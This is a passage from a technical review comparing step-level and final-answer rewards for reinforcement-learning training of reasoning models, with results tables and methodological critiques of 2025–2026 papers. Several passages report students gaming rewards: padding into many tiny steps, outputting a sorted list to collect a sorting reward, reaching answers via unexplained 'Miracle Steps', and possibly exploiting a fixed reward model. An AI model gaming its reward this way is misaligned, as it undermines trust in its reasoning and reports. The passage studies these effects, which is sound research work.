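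The guarantee is also of limited use in GRPO, which uses one reward per response. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) shows that the shaping bonus in this case reduces to the potential of the final state. If that potential is 0, all the rollouts for a problem get the same bonus, which GRPO removes when it subtracts their average reward, so eight wrong answers still produce no update. If it isn't 0, the rollouts can get different bonuses, but the bonus is simply a score added to the final-answer reward and has the same risks as any weighted sum.

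Shaping can therefore help with unsolved problems only if the update credits steps separately. *SHAPE* (2026) does this by giving step $k$ the advantage

$$A_k=R_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\big(\gamma_k\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. A step that raises the potential from 0.4 to 0.6 earns $0.2\alpha$ if $\gamma_k$ is 1. SHAPE lowers $\gamma_k$ for longer steps, so at 0.9 the same progress would earn only $0.14\alpha$. This deliberately gives up the strict guarantee in order to discourage padding, although the paper proves that correct solutions still earn more in total than incorrect ones.

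Klassen notes that a good potential would approximate the highest expected reward still attainable from each state. For a mathematics problem, this is roughly the chance of reaching the correct answer from the text so far. A student model that has never solved the problem has little basis for estimating this chance, so an expert trace could be used to estimate it roughly instead.

### Letting the final answer decide when step scores count

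A gate avoids choosing a weight by using step scores only where the final answer leaves something undecided. In VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues apply this rule to each group of rollouts:

- If some answers are correct and some are wrong, the update is ordinary GRPO and ignores the step scores.
- If all the answers are wrong, the update uses only the step scores.
- If all the answers are correct, there is no update from either reward.

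The step scores come from an existing process reward model that others trained on mathematics, so VeriGate doesn't need expert traces for its problems. For each step, VeriGate adds up the scores from that step to the end of the response. It then subtracts the group's average of these sums and divides by their standard deviation, whereas *DeepSeekMath*'s step-level version of GRPO normalizes the scores before adding them up.

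*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same process reward model only to find the first wrong step in an incorrect response. Its method, VPPO, gives every token of a correct response a value of 1. In an incorrect response, the tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. VPPO then averages the values within each response and subtracts the group's mean of those averages. No token in an incorrect response gets more than 0.5, so the response cannot outrank a correct one that took a different route.

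Suppose again that all eight attempts at the counting problem fail, with one rollout getting the first two of four steps right and the other seven getting only the first. If a correct step scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and all steps have the same length, the basic versions of the two methods give these advantages:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGate, better rollout | 3.20 | 1.31 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
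| VeriGate, other seven | 1.31 | −0.59 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| VPPO, better rollout | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| VPPO, other seven | 0.36 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

Unlike *DeepSeekMath*'s version, both methods reinforce every correct step here, and both discourage every wrong one.

A drawback of VeriGate's sums is that early steps have more scores left to add up. If all four steps scored 1 in every rollout and only the stated answer was wrong, the advantages would be 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the update would discourage the last step even though it scored 1. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the student gains nothing by shifting all the sums for a problem equally. But a writing style that adds 0.1 to each step score raises the sums more for early steps and for responses with many steps.

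These are the average scores over six mathematics benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on MATH:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant without step scores | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores as the only reward | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, with the gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The gate matters more than how the step scores are assigned. Adding it to the crudest use of step scores raised the result from 10.0% to 26.7%, and assigning credit step by step added only another 1.1 points. Agrawal and colleagues also tried adding the final-answer reward to every step's score on every problem, but giving that reward more weight brought no consistent improvement.

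The paper reports accuracy gains over GRPO of about 20% for this student and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, averaging the relative gains on each benchmark. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6, and about two-thirds of the smaller student's gain came from one benchmark, AMC.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained the smaller student on only the 2,969 MATH problems for which a first pass of GRPO had found no correct answers. VeriGate averaged 24.7%, compared with 14.9% for GRPO. This is direct evidence that step scores help where final-answer rewards fail. However, ordinary GRPO did just as well when used on all of MATH, so training on the hardest problems alone is probably a mistake.

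VPPO relies on wrong responses containing useful work. Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong responses and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct part made up 34% of the response. They also had the student continue from the correct part of its failed attempts at 30 AIME problems. It solved eight that it had failed to solve in 32 attempts from scratch. But the student made 32 new attempts from each partial solution, so some of those successes may be due to the extra attempts.

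The process reward model doesn't have to be very accurate for this purpose. On wrong solutions with known errors, it found the exact first error 63% of the time, stopped too early 25% of the time, and stopped too late only 7% of the time. Stopping too early leaves some correct steps unrewarded, which is less harmful than stopping too late and rewarding a wrong step.

The results are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks:

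| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 34.0 | 37.0 | 43.3 |
| Weighted sum, 80% on steps | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| VPPO | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

The weighted sum did worse than GRPO for all three students. VPPO did better, with a lead of 1.0 to 1.5 points over the second row, which is the fairer comparison because neither method divides by the standard deviation. Raising the value of the correct part from 0.5 to 0.9 removed the benefit for the smaller base model, which fell slightly below GRPO.

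An expert trace could replace the process reward model in either method. In VPPO, the scorer might then mark a valid route as an error because it differs from the expert's, but only in responses with wrong answers.

A gate can also correct individual token scores. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) sets the expert's negative scores to zero in correct responses and its positive scores to zero in wrong ones. A correct response therefore never loses reward for wording to which the expert assigns low probability, but correct steps in a wrong response no longer receive positive scores.

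### Using the rewards in sequence

SRL followed by RLVR is one example of using step rewards to prepare the student for final-answer rewards. *Residual Advantage* (2026) tested whether the order matters by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with both on-policy distillation and a final-answer reward. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave an average accuracy of 28.4%. Adding the two objectives gave 25.8% to 26.1%, depending on the weight, compared with 25.7% for the final-answer reward alone. The paper's own single-stage method reached 29.3%, so training on both at once can work if the two objectives are combined more carefully than by adding them.

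The phases can also alternate. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a schedule that switches between distillation and reinforcement learning and never optimizes both in the same update. It argues that reinforcement learning narrows the range of the student's responses, and that a period of distillation widens it again.

Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, start with the expert instead of the student. Their reasoning is that a larger model solves more of the problems, so it learns more from final-answer rewards. The dense feedback in their work is the expert's probability for each token and not a score for each step. The full sequence has four stages:

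1. GRPO trains the expert with a final-answer reward.
2. The expert writes solutions, and the student learns to match its token probabilities on them.
3. The student writes its own responses, and on-policy distillation scores them.
4. GRPO trains the student with a final-answer reward, on problems that the earlier stages did not use.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B with experts of 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the first four rows of the table, the early stages used all the training problems and there was no fourth stage. In the last three, the early stages used only half. The scores are accuracy on MATH, with standard errors of about one point:

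| Training | 8B expert | 14B expert |
|---|---|---|
| Stages 1 to 3 | 79.3% | 78.6% |
| Without stage 1 | 71.5% | 72.8% |
| Without stage 2 | 77.6% | 77.1% |
| Without stage 3 | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| Stages 1 to 3, half the problems | 75.4% | 76.3% |
| The same, then GRPO on the other half | 78.5% | 78.7% |
| The same, then GRPO on the first half again | 75.7% | 75.6% |

GRPO on the student alone reached 75.9%. Starting with an expert that had not gone through stage 1 was worse than using no expert, even though the expert was five to eight times the student's size. The same happened with a 70-billion-parameter Llama expert and an 8-billion-parameter student. The student scored 55.4% with the untrained expert, 59.8% with GRPO alone and 62.1% with the trained expert.

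With the 8-billion-parameter expert, the final stage raised accuracy from 75.4% to 78.5%. Repeating the earlier problems raised it by only 0.3 points, so the improvement came from new problems rather than longer training. On AIME 2024, the final stage raised accuracy from 22.0% to 23.7%, which is within the margin of error.

Using all the problems in the first three stages gave 79.3%, and keeping half of them for the student was no better. The expert-first route took about four times as much computation as GRPO on the student alone. Giving the student that much extra GRPO training raised its score only to 76.1%, so the additional computation doesn't explain the result.

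### Fading out the expert

A fixed sequence requires the trainer to decide in advance when to switch. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, let the student's progress decide. Their method, GATS, adds on-policy distillation to GRPO with the weight

$$\lambda_t=\max\left(1-\frac{M_{S,t}}{M_T},\,0\right)$$

where $M_{S,t}$ is the student's recent average success rate on the training tasks and $M_T$ is the expert's average at the end of its own training. If the expert succeeds on 60% of tasks, the weight is 0.75 when the student succeeds on 15% and 0.25 when it reaches 45%. Once the student reaches 60%, GATS removes the expert permanently and training continues with GRPO alone.

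Huang and colleagues chose this rule after training several versions of one student for 15 steps, with and without the expert. Distillation helped less as the student's success rate approached the expert's, and became harmful once the student's rate was higher.

Because GATS needs the expert only at the start, the expert can be smaller than the student. Huang and colleagues used experts of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that GRPO had already trained on the same tasks. The table shows average success rates on household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments:

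| | 1.5B expert, 7B student | 1.5B expert, 14B student | 3B expert, 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert itself | 40.9% | 40.9% | 50.8% |
| GRPO alone | 53.0% | 61.9% | 53.0% |
| GRPO and distillation, fixed weight | 39.1% | 40.9% | 51.2% |
| ATOD, which fades on a preset schedule | 49.7% | 47.7% | 61.2% |
| GATS | 64.8% | 66.3% | 64.7% |

With a fixed weight, every student finished within two points of its expert, even when GRPO alone would have taken it more than 20 points higher. GATS scored 4.4 to 11.9 points higher than GRPO.

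The evidence that the weight has to follow the student's progress is weaker. On three of the test sets, GATS averaged 69.7%, while a weight that fell steadily to zero over the first 20 updates gave 68.3%. Stretching that decline to 40, 60 and 80 updates gave 59.6%, 63.3% and 63.5%. Because these scores show no clear trend as the decline gets longer, results probably vary by several points between training runs, and GATS's 1.4-point lead over the best preset schedule could be chance. In practice, GATS helps because the trainer doesn't have to search for a good schedule.

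GATS also measures progress by an average over all tasks, so it may remove the expert while some tasks are still beyond the student. On those tasks, groups in which every attempt fails again produce no update.

### Signs of conflict in a training log

The most direct check is to count how often a wrong response gets a higher combined reward than a correct one in the same group. With a weighted sum, this can happen only if the step reward has more than half the weight. A second check uses groups in which every answer is correct. If responses that solve the problem differently from the expert keep getting negative advantages in these groups, the step reward is discouraging valid solutions.

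As with any learned reward, a step reward that rises while the final-answer reward stays flat is a warning sign. Agrawal and colleagues saw this when they trained on the product of the step scores. But on very hard problems, the final-answer reward may stay near zero under any method, so a flat final-answer reward isn't enough to show that the two rewards conflict. A second step scorer that isn't used in training can help. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, the student trained on the product averaged 0.51 from the scorer used in its training and 0.03 from another. VeriGate's student averaged 0.20 and 0.14, which suggests that it had learned less about how to get high scores from one particular scorer.

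Response length is also worth logging, in both steps and tokens. In Agrawal and colleagues' work, wrong responses that earned high step scores tended to be longer. When Liu and colleagues rewarded everything before the first error, their student learned to split its work into many tiny steps. In one example, it used 26 steps on a problem that another version of the student solved in four. They largely fixed this by withholding the reward from the last part of the correct text, which also raised average accuracy from 34.4% to 35.4%.

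When a student trains with a live expert, a success rate that levels off near the expert's own can be a sign that the expert is holding the student back. In Huang and colleagues' runs, students with a fixed distillation weight improved quickly and then stalled near the expert's success rate, while students trained with GRPO alone started more slowly and caught up. A trainer who sees this plateau can save a checkpoint, remove the expert and continue with the final-answer reward. If accuracy starts to rise again, the expert's guidance was probably limiting the student.

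## Accuracy and soundness compared with final-answer and heuristic rewards

Even when a trainer can already check final answers, adding step rewards might raise accuracy or make the written reasoning sounder. Improving one doesn't guarantee improving the other.

### A direct comparison on grade-school problems

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compares five rewards for training Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K. Only the reward differed between runs, which all used GRPO with five rollouts per problem and five passes through the 7,473 training problems.

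Their step reward uses the calculations marked in GSM8K's human-written solutions. A program extracts the student's calculations, checks which ones match the reference, and gives the response the fraction that match. There is a penalty if the student writes more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. The final-answer reward is 1 or 0, and the mixtures are weighted sums of the two. These are the reported results on the 1,319 test questions:

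| Reward | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.73% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.10% |
| 50% steps, 50% final answer | 57.40% |
| 10% steps, 90% final answer | 49.30% |
| Final answer only | 53.75% |
| No training | 33.13% |

Step rewards beat final-answer rewards by ten points here, whereas SRL beat RLVR by only about one point. The standard error of a difference between two of these scores is about 1.9 points, so the choice of test questions doesn't explain the ten-point gap.

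Chance differences between training runs might explain part of the ten-point gap, because Palandye and colleagues ran each condition only once. The 10% mixture scored 4.5 points below the final-answer reward. They attribute this to conflict between the two signals, but the signals should conflict more in a 50% mixture, which scored higher than both the 10% mixture and the final-answer reward. If chance lowered the 10% mixture's score by several points, it could also have widened the gap.

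The untrained score is a poor baseline because it comes from a prompt that asked for an answer without any reasoning, while the trained students wrote out their steps. The reported 30.6-point improvement therefore includes whatever the student would have gained just from being allowed to reason.

Step rewards also seem less necessary for GSM8K than for some other tasks. A student that succeeds a third of the time fails all five attempts in only 13% of groups, so final-answer rewards already produce plenty of updates. The step reward is one fraction per response, so any improvement came from ranking whole responses differently, not from crediting individual steps. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally gives the answer, so even the steps-only reward partly depends on getting the answer right.

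### A doubt about the headline figure

Palandye and colleagues describe the scores as final-answer accuracy, but they take them from a value that the training software logs as "reward/mean@1", a name for an average reward. If the software scored the test questions with each run's own reward, the steps-only score would be the average fraction of matching calculations, and the table's rows would measure different things.

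The arithmetic gives some support to this suspicion. Scores of 53.75% and 33.13% correspond to 709 and 437 correct answers out of 1,319. But no whole number of correct answers gives 63.73%, since 840 would be 63.68% and 841 would be 63.76%. An average of fractions could easily give it. The mixtures' scores seem to be rounded to one decimal place, so they can't be checked this way.

If the scores measure something other than final-answer accuracy, such as average step reward, that would also help explain why they mostly rise with the weight on steps. A response with three of its four calculations right but a wrong answer would score 0.75 on step reward and zero on accuracy. The odd figure could instead be a typing error. Grading the responses from all five runs with the same answer checker would settle the question. Until someone does that, the ten-point gap is weak evidence that step rewards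 improve accuracy.

### The reasoning in the same experiment

In the abstract, Palandye and colleagues write that steps-only training produced more valid reasoning and solutions closer to the reference length than final-answer training did. Their own measurements on 45 test questions show the opposite:

| Reward | Valid traces | Difference from reference length, in steps | Matching steps |
|---|---|---|---|
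| No training | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| Steps only | 0.22 | 6.49 | 0.64 |
| Final answer only | 0.40 | 3.64 | 0.77 |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.84 |

The steps-only student wrote valid reasoning for 10 of the 45 questions, compared with 18 for the final-answer student and 27 for the mixture. It also had the lowest share of matching steps, even though its reward measured them. The gap between 10 and 18 could be chance, but the gap between 10 and 27 is much harder to explain that way. The mixture's small weight on the final answer may have kept its student from writing unnecessary steps, though this again rests on one run.

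The sample contains equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions. Solutions of six or more steps make up a third of the sample but only 11% of the full test set, so any tendency to ramble on long problems affects the results about three times as much as it would on the full set.

The validity scores may also be unreliable. Palandye and colleagues used GPT-4o to label types of error but do not say who or what judged validity. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, tested GPT-4o on similar labels for 200 GSM8K solutions and found that it agreed with human annotators 57.8% of the time. Half of the solutions contained no error, so always answering "no error" would have scored 50%.

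### What simple rules can distinguish

A heuristic reward uses a hand-written rule and no expert trace. The rule may check the format of a response, its length, or whether each calculation is true. The table applies several rewards to four responses to the counting problem. The last column is the share of the expert's four results (33, 20, 6 and 47) that appear in the response:

| Response | Format | True calculations | Final answer | Expert's results |
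|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33, 20 and 6, then 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 33, 20 and 6, then 33 + 20 + 6 = 59 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 33, 20 and 6, then 33 + 20 = 47 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs of 15, giving 42 + 5 = 47 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The format rule doesn't distinguish between them. Checking the calculations catches the false sum in the third response but misses the wrong method in the second, because 33 + 20 + 6 is 59. Comparing results with those of the expert fails to catch the false sum and penalizes the valid alternative.

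Even so, heuristic rewards can raise accuracy considerably. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models on mathematics without checking any answers. Their format reward is 1 if the response follows the conventions of a written solution. To this they add a length reward:

$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}1-\left(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & 0\le x\le p\\[6pt] 1-2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & p<x\le 1\end{cases}$$

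Here $x$ is the response's length as a fraction of the maximum, and $p$ is the preferred fraction, normally 0.5. With their limit of 3,072 tokens, the preferred length is 1,536 tokens. A well-formatted wrong answer of that length gets a reward of 2, while a well-formatted correct answer of 500 tokens gets about 1.5.

These are the average scores on three mathematics benchmarks:

| Student | Untrained | Format | Format and length | Correct answer |
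|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 13.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 32.9 |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 38.7 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved about as much with the format reward as with the final-answer reward for about 15 updates, by which time the student had made roughly 85% of its total improvement. Progress with the format reward then levelled off. The format-and-length student finished 3.8 points ahead of the final-answer student, but more than half of that lead comes from two AIME problems, so it is less impressive than it looks. The Llama student benefited much less from the format reward than from the final-answer reward.

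Xin and colleagues conclude that early training mostly teaches models to present answers they can already work out. A step reward may have the same effect, especially when a program has to find the student's calculations before scoring them. If researchers compare the trained student only with the untrained one, they can therefore attribute improvements to the expert's reasoning that a reward for formatting alone would also have produced. Palandye and colleagues did not include a format-only condition.

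Two studies with such a condition suggest that expert traces add something. In ActionOPD, rewarding any valid action helped far less than rewarding agreement with the expert. Li and colleagues compared SPEAR's expert milestones with Logic-RL, a heuristic that gives partial credit when the format or the answer isn't fully right. They tested both on two student models with three reinforcement-learning algorithms. Averaged over four benchmarks, Logic-RL added 0.2 to 0.5 points to the underlying algorithm's score and SPEAR added 1.9 to 2.3. SPEAR improved all 24 individual scores, which is unlikely to be chance even though some of the scores may come from single runs.

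### Rewarding the structure of the reasoning

A more elaborate heuristic looks at how the steps of a response connect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, proposed one that requires neither answers nor expert traces:

1. The trainer splits the student's reasoning into steps, and a small embedding model turns each step into a vector.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar steps. Ideally, each group corresponds to a kind of reasoning, such as planning, calculating or checking.
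3. The trainer draws a graph in which each group is a node. Two nodes are linked if a step from one group directly follows a step from the other.
4. The student's reward depends on the shape of the graph.

The reward is

$$SR=\frac{C}{2}+\frac{1}{1+L}$$

$C$ measures how often two neighbours of the same node are linked to each other, and $L$ is the average number of links on the shortest path between two nodes. If the student only plans, then calculates, then checks, the graph is a chain of three nodes, with $C = 0$, $L = 4/3$ and a reward of 0.43. If the student also returns from checking to planning, all three nodes are linked, $C$ and $L$ are both 1, and the reward is 1, its maximum.

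The formula doesn't use the truth of any step. Changing the last minus sign in the counting problem to a plus would probably leave that step in the same group and the reward unchanged. These are the averages over four mathematics benchmarks when each reward is used with GRPO:

| Student | Untrained | Final-answer reward | Structure reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.70 | 23.34 | 20.65 |
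| Qwen3-4B | 64.51 | 71.66 | 72.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.08 | 71.24 | 70.23 |

The structure reward did half a point better than the final-answer reward with Qwen3-4B, but worse with the other two student models. The Qwen3-4B lead comes from a single run and depends on AMC 2023. The structure reward scored lower on AIME 2025 and Minerva Math.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether responses with a high structure reward tend to be correct, even though the reward doesn't check correctness. For each AIME 2025 problem, they sampled 256 responses from the untrained Qwen3-4B and picked the one with the highest reward. This raised accuracy from 23% for a random choice to 50%, the maximum possible because only half of the problems had any correct response in the sample.

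One possible reason is that the reward identifies responses that finished. The untrained model's responses on AIME averaged 7,728 tokens, and the limit during training was 8,192, so many may have been cut off. If the software could not extract steps from unfinished reasoning, those responses would have scored poorly. Wang and colleagues do not test this, but they acknowledge that their checks cannot establish whether the written reasoning is valid or led to the answer. Comparing the structure reward with a bonus for finishing within the limit would help test this explanation.

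### Correct answers from unsound reasoning

Higher accuracy doesn't prove better reasoning either. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two kinds of puzzle whose full solutions a program can check. In one, activity scheduling, the model must choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible. Each puzzle has only one best schedule, so the program can check both the number of activities and which ones the model chose.

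They trained students with several rewards. One checked only the number. Another required the exact schedule, and a third gave partial credit for the part of the schedule that was right before the first mistake. The table shows how often the most common answer among 256 attempts was correct:

| Reward | Right number of activities | Right activities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.4% |
| Final number only | 68% | 34% |
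| Exact schedule | 74% | 72% |
| Partial credit | 75% | 71% |

A student trained on the number alone often got the number right but the schedule wrong. Rewarding the schedule nearly eliminated this mismatch and slightly improved accuracy on the number. Partial credit did no better than requiring an exact match.

On the other puzzle, finding the longest increasing sequence in a list, the student rewarded for the final number stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates. Adding a small format bonus restored the written reasoning, but the student still rarely found the right sequence. Alam and Rastogi conclude that the trained students relied on rules of thumb, because features of the list predicted their answers well. But those features included intermediate results from a standard algorithm for the puzzle, so the answers of a student that solved it properly would have been predictable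 too.

Flawed reasoning can also lead to a correct answer in ordinary mathematics. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a Qwen3-4B model trained on final answers. In some solutions, the model made several failed attempts and then abruptly wrote the right result without deriving it, a jump they call a "Miracle Step". When they made the model answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of flawed solution. The model may have memorized some of these answers from its earlier training, though this experiment doesn't prove it. A final-answer reward reinforces a Miracle Step as strongly as a proper derivation.

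### When the reasoning itself earns a reward

Rewarding an intermediate step can lower accuracy if the student can earn the reward without solving the problem. The usual solution to the scheduling puzzle starts by sorting the activities by finishing time. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded a student only for sorting them correctly, its accuracy on the puzzle fell to almost zero because it learned to give the sorted list as its answer.

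They then switched to the final-answer reward partway through training. The student recovered if the switch came after 10 updates on sorting, but after 30 it could no longer improve even on its training problems. A trainer who starts with step rewards should therefore check early that the student can still finish problems. Combining the sorting reward with rewards for the number and the schedule prevented the collapse but did not make the student better at sorting.

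Sorting also seems to have mattered less to the answers than the written solutions suggest. Student models trained on whole schedules usually began with a list they presented as sorted, but it was exactly right only about 2% of the time. They still found the right schedule for most puzzles when given 256 attempts. A partly sorted list may have been enough, or the list may have had little effect on the answer.

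Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, had more success by checking many claims in each response while keeping the final-answer reward. Their method, verifiable process supervision (VPS), starts with SFT on a fixed format so that a program can find each claim. During reinforcement learning, the student earns reward for its answer and for each claim that passes a check. VPS gives more weight to the kinds of claim the student still gets wrong most often. The checks don't use expert traces.

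On GSM8K, they checked whether each calculation was true and whether the final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning. The student was Qwen3-0.6B:

| Training | Accuracy | True calculations | Answer matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| GRPO | 76.0% | 68.1% | 64.7% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| VPS | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

VPS made the reasoning much more consistent but did not make the answers more accurate. Kim and colleagues write that final-answer training made the arithmetic worse, but the table shows a slight improvement over SFT. The match between the reasoning and the answer did get worse. The improvement with VPS covers only the properties it rewarded. For example, a student could pass the arithmetic check by writing correct calculations that have nothing to do with the problem.

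The same pattern was more extreme in chess. After SFT, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 98% of the time chose the move that its own analysis rated highest. Final-answer training raised its accuracy from 21.5% to 54.1%, but the model then contradicted its analysis in 69% of positions. With VPS, it scored 54.5% and its choice almost always agreed with its analysis. Although the two methods are almost equally accurate, VPS is clearly better if people will rely on the written explanation.

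Mang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning more broadly, using a checklist that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for each problem and that was meant to accept any valid method. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to score responses against the checklist from 0 to 10. The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on this score instead of the final-answer reward. Like Palandye and colleagues' reward, the score is a single number for the whole response.

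To measure soundness, they had Gemini check the reasoning in responses with correct answers. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one fully sound solution among 1,024 attempts was 26.7% with final-answer training and 62.6% with the checklist. Across their tests, the numbers of four kinds of flaw changed as follows:

| Flaw in a solution with the right answer | Final-answer reward | Checklist reward |
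|---|---|---|
| Result appears without a derivation | 175 | 50 |
| Operation used without checking that it is allowed | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The student wrote longer solutions and made more harmless mistakes in them. Mang and colleagues think this is because it spelled out more of its reasoning. Longer responses were somewhat less likely to be fully correct, so the improvement didn't come from length alone.

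Gemini wrote the checklists, provided the scores used to train the reward model and judged the results, so the student may partly have learned to write what Gemini scores highly. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's judgments with those of human experts and found good agreement and no bias towards the checklist-trained student. The reward model was less reliable, and 17.6% of the responses it gave a perfect 10 contained unsound reasoning. Because the reward model stays fixed during training, the student may also learn to exploit its mistakes.

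*Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses judgements about the reasoning to remove rollouts whose reasoning quality doesn't match the correctness of their final answer. A correct answer reached through bad reasoning then has no influence on training, whereas it would count as a success under an ordinary final-answer reward.

### Putting the expert's rollouts in the student's group

Even without step rewards, expert traces can help the student with problems it has not solved. R3 starts the student partway through an expert solution. Gan and colleagues add complete expert attempts to the student's GRPO group and score every attempt with a final-answer reward.

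In Gan and colleagues' work on web agents, the expert model, GPT-5.5, attempted each of the 407 training tasks twice and completed 139 of them at least once. For those 139 tasks, a group contains six attempts by the 9-billion-parameter student and the expert's one or two successful attempts. If the student fails all six times and the expert succeeded twice, the average reward is 0.25. Gan and colleagues subtract this average from each reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, so each expert attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each student attempt has an advantage of −0.25.

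Training then makes the expert's actions more likely, much as SFT would, and the student's failed actions less likely. GPT-5.5's token probabilities are not available, so the update compares the student's current probability for each expert token with the student's probability for that token at the start of the round. The clip removes the incentive to raise that probability by more than 28% in one round, however strongly the expert preferred the token.

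After SFT, the student completed 12 of 174 test tasks. After ten rounds with expert rollouts, it completed 23, or 13.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is 1.1 to 11.5 percentage points. The share of tasks it completed at least once in six attempts also rose, from 14.4% to 21.3%, so it probably learned to do some new tasks and did not just become more consistent on those it could already do.

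The student improved when it selected numbered elements on the page, but when it had to give pixel coordinates, it went only from 13 completed tasks to 14. It also made almost no progress on tasks whose reference solution took more than eight steps. Most test tasks shared a template with a training task. Of the 15 that didn't, the student completed one before training and one after. Gan and colleagues trained each version once.

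Gan and colleagues tried ten configurations of plain GRPO without success, but these differed in other settings too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the expert rollouts. They also don't report results for SFT on the same GPT-5.5 attempts. The original SFT used other demonstrations, so some of the improvement may come from the additional expert data rather than from putting it in the GRPO group.

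Unlike step rewards, this approach doesn't require the trainer to divide anything into steps, and a student that succeeds by a different route earns the same reward as the expert. But the expert must complete the task, and only a step reward could distinguish between the student's failed attempts. None of these studies tested both methods with the same expert traces and the same student, so they don't show whether that distinction is worth the extra work.

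## What step rewards cost in tokens and training time

Most experiments with step rewards compare methods after the same number of updates or passes through the data. This can mislead, because scoring steps takes extra generated tokens and GPU time that could have gone toward more updates with a final-answer reward. Some step rewards add almost no compute to an update, while others multiply it by ten or more.

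### Scoring steps without an expert trace

The best evidence on token use and training time comes from step rewards that don't use expert traces. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model (PRM) on labels that people gave to individual steps of mathematical solutions. Human labels are expensive, so later work looked for ways to score steps automatically.

A Monte Carlo reward replaces the human labeller with sampling. The trainer cuts the student's response at some point, has the student finish it several times from there, and counts how often the final answer is correct. That share estimates the value of the text so far, and a step's reward is the change in value from its start to its end. Suppose the student attempts the counting problem and the trainer samples four continuations after each step:

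| Text so far | Continuations that reach 47 | Estimated value | Reward for the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | – | 0.5 (assumed) | – |
| 33 multiples of 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20 multiples of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 33 + 20 + 6 | 0 of 4 | 0 | −0.75 |

A Monte Carlo reward requires only an answer key, but it works only if the student sometimes solves the problem. With eight rollouts, five cuts in each and four continuations per cut, the student makes 168 attempts. If its success rate is 0.1% and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is correct is about 15%. In practice the chance is lower, because continuations of the same flawed opening tend to fail together. When every attempt fails, every estimated value is 0 and the reward doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. Monte Carlo rewards are therefore of little use on the problems that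 expert traces are meant to help with.

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that ordinary GRPO already contains a rough version of this reward, which requires no extra tokens or training time. When several rollouts in a group begin with the same text, and most of them succeed while most of the others fail, their combined updates make that opening more likely. A variant that rescales the updates to account for these shared steps reached its peak accuracy in half as many training steps as ordinary GRPO.

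### Ten of every eleven tokens

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh and colleagues carried out 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They compared methods at the same budget, measured both in generated tokens and in training time. They wrote down each study's hypotheses and main comparisons before running it, but kept these plans in their own files rather than in a public registry.

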